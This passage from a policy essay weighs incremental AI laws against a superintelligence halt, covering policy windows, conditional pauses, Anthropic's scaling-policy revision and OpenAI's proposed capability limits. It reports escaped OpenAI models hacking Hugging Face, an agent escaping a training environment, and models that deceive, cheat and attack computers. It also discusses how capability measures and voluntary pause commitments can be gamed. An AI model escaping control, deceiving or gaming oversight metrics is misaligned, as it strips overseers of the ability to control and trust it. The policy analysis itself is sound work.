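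Governments gave up less under several of these agreements because substitutes existed. Refrigerators work without CFCs, and most armies could slow an attacker without anti-personnel mines. By the 1990s the United States was preparing to maintain its nuclear weapons with computer simulations and laboratory experiments instead of tests. From 2006 scientists learned to turn ordinary body cells into stem cells similar to embryonic ones, which removed much of the need for therapeutic cloning, though no treaty followed. Supporters of a ban on superintelligence argue that specialised AI could provide most of the benefits people want. If they are right, governments would give up less by agreeing to a ban, but a government that wants superintelligence for military power is unlikely to accept specialised medical AI as a substitute.

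The commercial stakes are also far higher for AI companies. CFCs brought in about 2 per cent of DuPont's revenue when it decided to give them up, and landmines were a minor product for the companies that made them. Frontier models are the main business of OpenAI and Anthropic, and investors have funded both in the expectation that the models will keep improving. DuPont could rely on its other products after giving up CFCs. The AI companies have no comparable business to fall back on, so they will probably fight a halt for longer than DuPont fought the phase-out of CFCs.

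## How deadlines, crises and conditional demands change the choice

A series of partial laws protects people only if the laws become strict enough before the danger arrives. If superintelligence is ten years away, AI rules that tightened as fast as the ozone treaty did would be strict enough in time, but rules that tightened as slowly as the nuclear test ban did would not.

### How many steps fit before the danger

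California Senator Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. After the governor vetoed it, the state passed a milder law, SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, about two years after SB 1047 was introduced. At roughly that pace, a bill introduced in December 2026 would take effect in late 2028.

Forecasters disagree about how much time is left. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a debate Patel published two weeks later, the researcher Ege Erdil gave about a 20 per cent chance that AI would improve itself past every human expert before 2029. His median estimate for full automation was 2040.

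There is time for one more step before 2029, and for six or seven before 2040. A campaigner might think three more laws are needed, perhaps audits, then licensing, then limits on capabilities. On Patel's forecast, AI would match the best researchers before the second law took effect. The third would take effect around the end of 2032, seven years before Erdil's median date. If we treat Erdil's two figures as points on one curve and draw a straight line between them, there is still about a 31 per cent chance that the third law comes too late, even if every bill passes on schedule.

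A short deadline doesn't automatically favour a full demand, because a halt takes time too. Serious talks on a nuclear test ban took five years to produce even a partial one. In a hypothetical case, a halt has a 10 per cent chance of being in force by 2040 but only a 1 per cent chance by 2029, while the three laws have a 40 per cent chance by 2040 and none by 2029. The campaigner should then prefer the laws if the danger is due in 2040 and the halt if it is due in 2029. Someone who thinks a single further law would be enough could prefer that law at either date.

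Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, worries about the same mismatch in speed. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he compares political institutions to Treebeard, the tree-like creature in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a day to say hello.

The two-year estimate is probably too long, because it includes the time lost to a veto. States can also work in parallel. Illinois enacted a yearly audit requirement nine months after Newsom signed SB 53. Legislatures can also ignore a subject for years and then pass a strict law within months of a disaster. If that happens, counting steps won't help much in predicting the law in 2029.

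### Policy windows

The political scientist John Kingdon gave an influential explanation of these bursts in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), based on health and transport policy in Washington. He described three mostly separate processes. Officials notice problems, specialists work on proposals, and the political situation changes with elections and the public mood. Occasionally an accident or an election opens what Kingdon called a policy window, a short period when advocates can attach a proposal to a problem that politicians want to solve. There is rarely time to develop a new proposal, so the advocates who benefit are usually those who already have one.

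Supporters of a full demand can use this theory to argue for stating the demand early. Kingdon found that a new idea needs a long period of "softening up", in which people hear it until it stops sounding strange. A halt that nobody has mentioned before a crisis will not become law during it. He also observed that a window can close because officials have passed something and believe they have dealt with the problem, even if they haven't. A weak law passed just after a disaster could therefore use up the best chance of a strict one.

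Incrementalists answer that governments in a hurry rely on the institutions they already have, as the ozone treaty's members relied on its expert panels. A president who wants to stop large training runs next week needs to know where the chips are and have inspectors who can enter the buildings.

The same movement could prepare both, with one group drafting a treaty while another builds a chip register. The two conflict when the window opens and a sponsor offers a weak bill. If passing any law would close the window, campaigners lose more by accepting the bill than they would in a quiet year. They lose more by holding out if the window will close in a few months anyway, and they seldom know which situation they are in.

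### What the incidents and the midterms changed

Escaped OpenAI models hacked Hugging Face in July 2026, which drew attention to a problem, and the November elections changed the political situation. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that by September, AI executives and researchers were asking governments, rivals and outside institutions to restrain the whole industry. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that racing ahead at all costs "seems absurd" to anyone who understands the stakes. Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, resigned and accused OpenAI and Anthropic of gambling with people's lives.

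Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons for slowing down. AI had begun to speed up the building of its successors, and the hack had shown how a group of agents could attack targets that had nothing to do with their task. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group, no better behaved, could take over much of the internet. His plan had three steps:

1. Each company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. Anthropic committed to this immediately.
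2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes such agreements difficult.
3. Democratic governments seek agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify it.

According to Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, the White House then published an accord advocating steps similar to the first of these and set up a hotline with China for reporting incidents. California's governor proposed much stricter rules, and members of Congress and the British Parliament introduced bills to ban superintelligence.

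By early December, Congress had still passed no frontier AI law, and no government had stopped a company from training a more capable model. Amodei wanted legislation to include speed limits that would prevent full recursive self-improvement, but he called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepted that the race was dangerous but objected to letting the industry police itself, especially when the proposal came from the head of the company that was winning.

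The midterms also changed less than the size of the Democratic victory suggests. From January, Democrats can decide which bills get hearings, but Donald Trump remains president until January 2029 and can veto any bill Congress passes before Patel's date. A treaty would need his support and a two-thirds vote in the Senate. Anyone who expects the danger before 2029 has to persuade Trump or many Republicans, whichever strategy they choose.

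Kingdon's emphasis on preparation fits these events well. Newsom's order revived parts of a 2024 bill, and ControlAI had a bill ready for a sympathetic MP to introduce. The events don't yet favour either strategy. Supporters of full demands were also prepared and got bills with sponsors, while supporters of milder measures got voluntary commitments, an executive order and proposals. None of these groups has won a strict law, though the new Congress has not met yet.

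### Pauses that wait for a trigger

Campaigners who can't win a halt today could instead make a conditional demand, in which strict limits take effect only when a stated trigger is met. During the 2023 online debate about pausing, some safety researchers preferred this to an immediate stop. They proposed that regulators test each new model for dangerous abilities, such as copying itself to other computers and surviving there without help. If a model could do, say, 80 per cent of the necessary tasks with 80 per cent reliability, its developer would have to stop until the developer could show that the danger would not arise.

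The proposal's supporters thought it would attract a much wider coalition, because few people object to the principle that nobody should build a very dangerous AI system. Companies would not have to give up anything they were already doing. Researchers would have more capable models to study when the pause came, and the failed test would be evidence for keeping the pause.

They admitted that a conditional pause is harder to explain than "Pause AI" and gives companies more details to manipulate. The regulator might also miss the moment to act, though it could set the trigger low to allow for error. One opponent objected that international agreements take years to negotiate, so governments that wait for a failed test before they start talking will have nothing to put into effect.

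Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, doubt that tests should be the main trigger, because testers can't look for a danger that nobody has thought of. They prefer a limit on the computing power used in training, which inspectors can measure before the model exists. An expert panel would lower the limit as training became more efficient, and could use test results to decide by how much. However, developers may already have passed such a limit. The largest already use well over 10^25 calculations, a figure common in regulatory proposals, so a ban on training above it would in practice be an immediate halt rather than a conditional one.

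A conditional law is worth less than an immediate halt because it can fail after it passes. If the trigger has a 70 per cent chance of going off in time, and governments have a 70 per cent chance of imposing the halt when it does, the law works about half the time. It is then the better choice only if it is at least twice as likely to pass as an immediate halt. It may well be, since politicians find it easier to promise a sacrifice than to make one, but that reluctance also makes them less likely to impose the halt when the trigger goes off.

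### Company scaling policies

AI companies adopted a voluntary version of this idea. In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which set out the safeguards required at each level of AI capability. The company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI. Supporters hoped other companies would copy such promises and legislators would then write them into law.

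Leahy and Gabe, two campaigners for an immediate stop, attacked the policies that year, complaining that Amodei had used Anthropic's to present a moratorium as the most extreme version of an extreme position. ARC, a nonprofit that promoted the policies, had called them a "pragmatic middle ground" between a moratorium and doing nothing. AI companies then repeated this to politicians, who concluded that most safety experts thought there was an acceptable way to keep building. Leahy and Gabe said that many of those experts privately wanted all progress to stop, and that promoting the policies without saying so was lying.

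A commenter answered that somebody who wants a $20 minimum wage can honestly campaign for $15, provided they don't hide their preference for $20. Another suggested that many of the experts didn't believe progress should stop. Holden Karnofsky, who supported the policies, did disclose his preference, writing in his 2023 essay *We're Not Ready* that the world would pause if it were up to him. He called the policies a good compromise with people who disagreed. But he did not want to be "even a small obstacle" to something bigger, and he worried that people would mistake his lack of active advocacy for opposition.

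Nobody has measured whether scaling policies reduced support for a moratorium. The experiments with a green energy nudge and a carbon tax make such an effect plausible, but they also suggest that being open about a mild measure's limits prevents it. Karnofsky, for example, told readers that the policies fell short of what he wanted.

The promise lasted less than two and a half years. On 24 February 2026 Anthropic released version 3.0 of the policy, which it described as keeping what had worked and adding transparency and accountability (Anthropic, 2026). Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* points out that the company had dropped a commitment not to move ahead if doing so would be dangerous. The company reasoned that following the rule blindly while competitors kept going would not make the world safer. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) replaces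 the commitment with recommendations for the whole industry, a safety roadmap, and regular risk reports with provision for outside review. An appendix covers commitments that depend on what competitors do. By 8 July the policy had reached version 3.4.

Karnofsky, by then at Anthropic, supported the change. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he acknowledges that some people will be upset, but says the company could always revise the policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if rivals did not make similar ones. Readers had easily got the impression that Anthropic was binding itself. Yudkowsky, quoted in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, said the policy had always been empty. A sceptic had earlier argued that its security rules were a list of tasks the company could complete whenever it chose, so it was hard to see how they would ever force it to stop.

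### Whether a promise its author can rewrite is a step or a substitute

Company policies did lead to legislation, though only to partial laws. GovAI lists SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act among the laws that used these policies as a foundation. A legislator who wants to require safety plans can point out that the largest companies already write them. Defenders of the policies add that campaigns for an immediate pause have achieved even less.

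These policies have not been a step towards a mandatory pause. No state has enacted a rule requiring development to stop when a model fails a test. Legislators copied the policies' paperwork requirements but left out the promise to pause, which was what made the policies conditional demands.

A company's promise to stop if its model becomes dangerous is least reliable as a substitute for law when that happens. Until then, the company gives up nothing by keeping the promise. But a dangerous model is also likely to be valuable, and rivals are likely to be close behind. Even a company that made the promise sincerely may decide that stopping alone would only let a worse company take the lead. The penalties in SB 53 don't solve this, because a company can avoid them by rewriting its promise before breaking it.

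Anthropic's explanation for the change is therefore a good argument for binding rules, because a law that covers every developer would remove that excuse. Campaigners can use the next company promise as a step towards regulation by asking legislators to write its trigger into law, have someone other than the company measure whether the trigger has been met, and stop the company from amending the promise. Without those changes, the promise mainly reassures people.

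### Building the off-switch first

MIRI's less dramatic request is that governments build the means to halt AI before they decide whether to use them, which deals with the time problem more directly. If a clear warning comes 18 months before a catastrophe, governments that need three years to find the chips, train inspectors and agree on rules will be too late to act on it, but governments that have already done most of this work and need only six more months will have time.

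Al Ramiah and colleagues describe what such a switch might include, drawing mainly on proposals by MIRI researchers. One of the paper's co-authors works at PauseAI. Chips could have a built-in cap on the calculations they perform, or need a licence that expires unless a regulator renews it. A global register would record who owns each advanced chip, and sellers would have to check who their customers were. Governments would control exports and set production quotas. The paper compares the system to income tax, where the law sets the rate, employers withhold the money before anyone can spend it, and auditors look for cheating afterwards. Some of these measures, particularly the changes to hardware, are not ready to use.

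AI companies have also offered some of what a conditional slowdown would require. The Decoder's *OpenAI now says "entirely automating everything is not the future we want"* reports that OpenAI's leaders called for an international body that could slow frontier development if needed. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gives figures on how much of its research AI performs, how well people oversee its agents and how it divides its computing power. A government could use regular figures of this kind, checked by outsiders, to decide when to trigger a slowdown.

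A government with an off-switch for AI development may never use it, and could even cite it as a reason to keep going, arguing that it can always stop later. A campaigner who wants a halt can reduce this risk by adding a trigger that starts the halt automatically unless officials publicly decide against it. Officials would then have to defend a decision to continue, and development would stop if they did nothing.

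### OpenAI's evolving limits

On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed in *People must remain in control of the future* that labs agree on limits to how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Such an agreement would be something between a company policy and a treaty. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) explains that the limits could loosen as safety methods improved and human abilities grew. A lab would have to show that it had enough safeguards before it passed each limit. OpenAI said it had paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, after an agent escaped from a training environment, and that the pause had carried "a real competitive cost". It wanted shared rules so that cautious labs would not fall behind.

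OpenAI suggested measuring capability by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. Perplexity is *e* raised to the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each word that actually came next. A model that always gives the correct word a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8. If that probability rises to one in four, the perplexity falls to 4. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thought this a good candidate for one measure among several, and thanked OpenAI for publishing its own figures.

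Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied for Anthropic with the company's figures and three objections. Companies measure perplexity after the first stage of training, so it misses much of what makes a finished model capable. The measurement is also easy to game. Finally, a limit on it would encourage companies to put more effort into reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve problems and write code, so a company could stay under the limit while its models became much better at hacking.

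The larger gap is that Altman and Brockman do not say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a lab that ignored it. A conditional demand commits nobody to anything unless it specifies a trigger. Downes (2026) concluded in *People must remain in control of the future* that the proposal amounts to having no limits. That is accurate about the text, but too harsh if other labs and a government now fill in the missing parts.

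OpenAI's principles are still stricter in form than SB 53. They would require a lab to stop at each limit until it had shown its safeguards, a requirement that resembles the safety condition in the Future of Life Institute's 2025 statement. An advocate could publicly accept the principles and then press OpenAI to support a statute with numerical limits.

### Pausing now or at human level

Some supporters of a pause think it should begin when AI reaches roughly human ability. They argue that AI is not catastrophically dangerous before then, and that models at that level could help with safety research. They also fear that a pause that seemed unnecessary would cause a backlash and leave no support for a later one.

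Amodei uses a version of this argument to explain why he rejected a pause in 2023 but wants to slow down now. He doubts anyone could have made good use of the extra time in 2023, and compares studying the risks of that year's models to learning human psychology from bacteria. He says current models can deceive, cheat and attack computers, so researchers can study how they go wrong. He thinks an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk.

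In mid-2026 supporters of pausing as soon as possible replied that nobody can stop the industry at a precise moment, because governments will take time to act while the models keep improving. They also expected one pause to make another easier, since governments would already have the systems in place and the public would have seen a pause work. Critics of this second argument pointed out that many people became less willing to accept restrictions after the pandemic. But lockdowns disrupted everyone's life, while a pause on training new models would barely affect most people.

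Dickens (2026), in *Pausing AI at human level seems harder than pausing ASAP*, adds that human-level AI would be worth so much money that companies would fight harder to keep developing AI. If human-level AI could speed up safety research, it could probably speed up the development of stronger AI even more, because progress in capabilities is easier to measure. Small secret projects would then become harder to catch. Dickens concedes that AI might take enough jobs by then to make the public demand a pause.

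A campaigner could weigh these arguments by multiplying the chance of winning a pause by what researchers would achieve during it. If a two-year pause has a 30 per cent chance now and a 10 per cent chance once AI reaches human level, waiting makes sense only if each year of research would be worth more than three times as much at that later stage. If job losses raised the later chance to 40 per cent, waiting would be better even if the research were no more productive, provided the danger didn't arrive first.

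The disagreement over whether to pause AI as soon as possible or at human level may not last long. Dickens notes that by the time governments have the political support and the rules for a pause, AI might already be at human level. If a treaty takes as long as the partial test ban did, it would arrive near the end of 2031, and Patel forecasts that AI will have passed human researchers by then. Someone who wants to pause at human level would therefore need to start on the chip register and the negotiations about as early as someone who wants to pause today.
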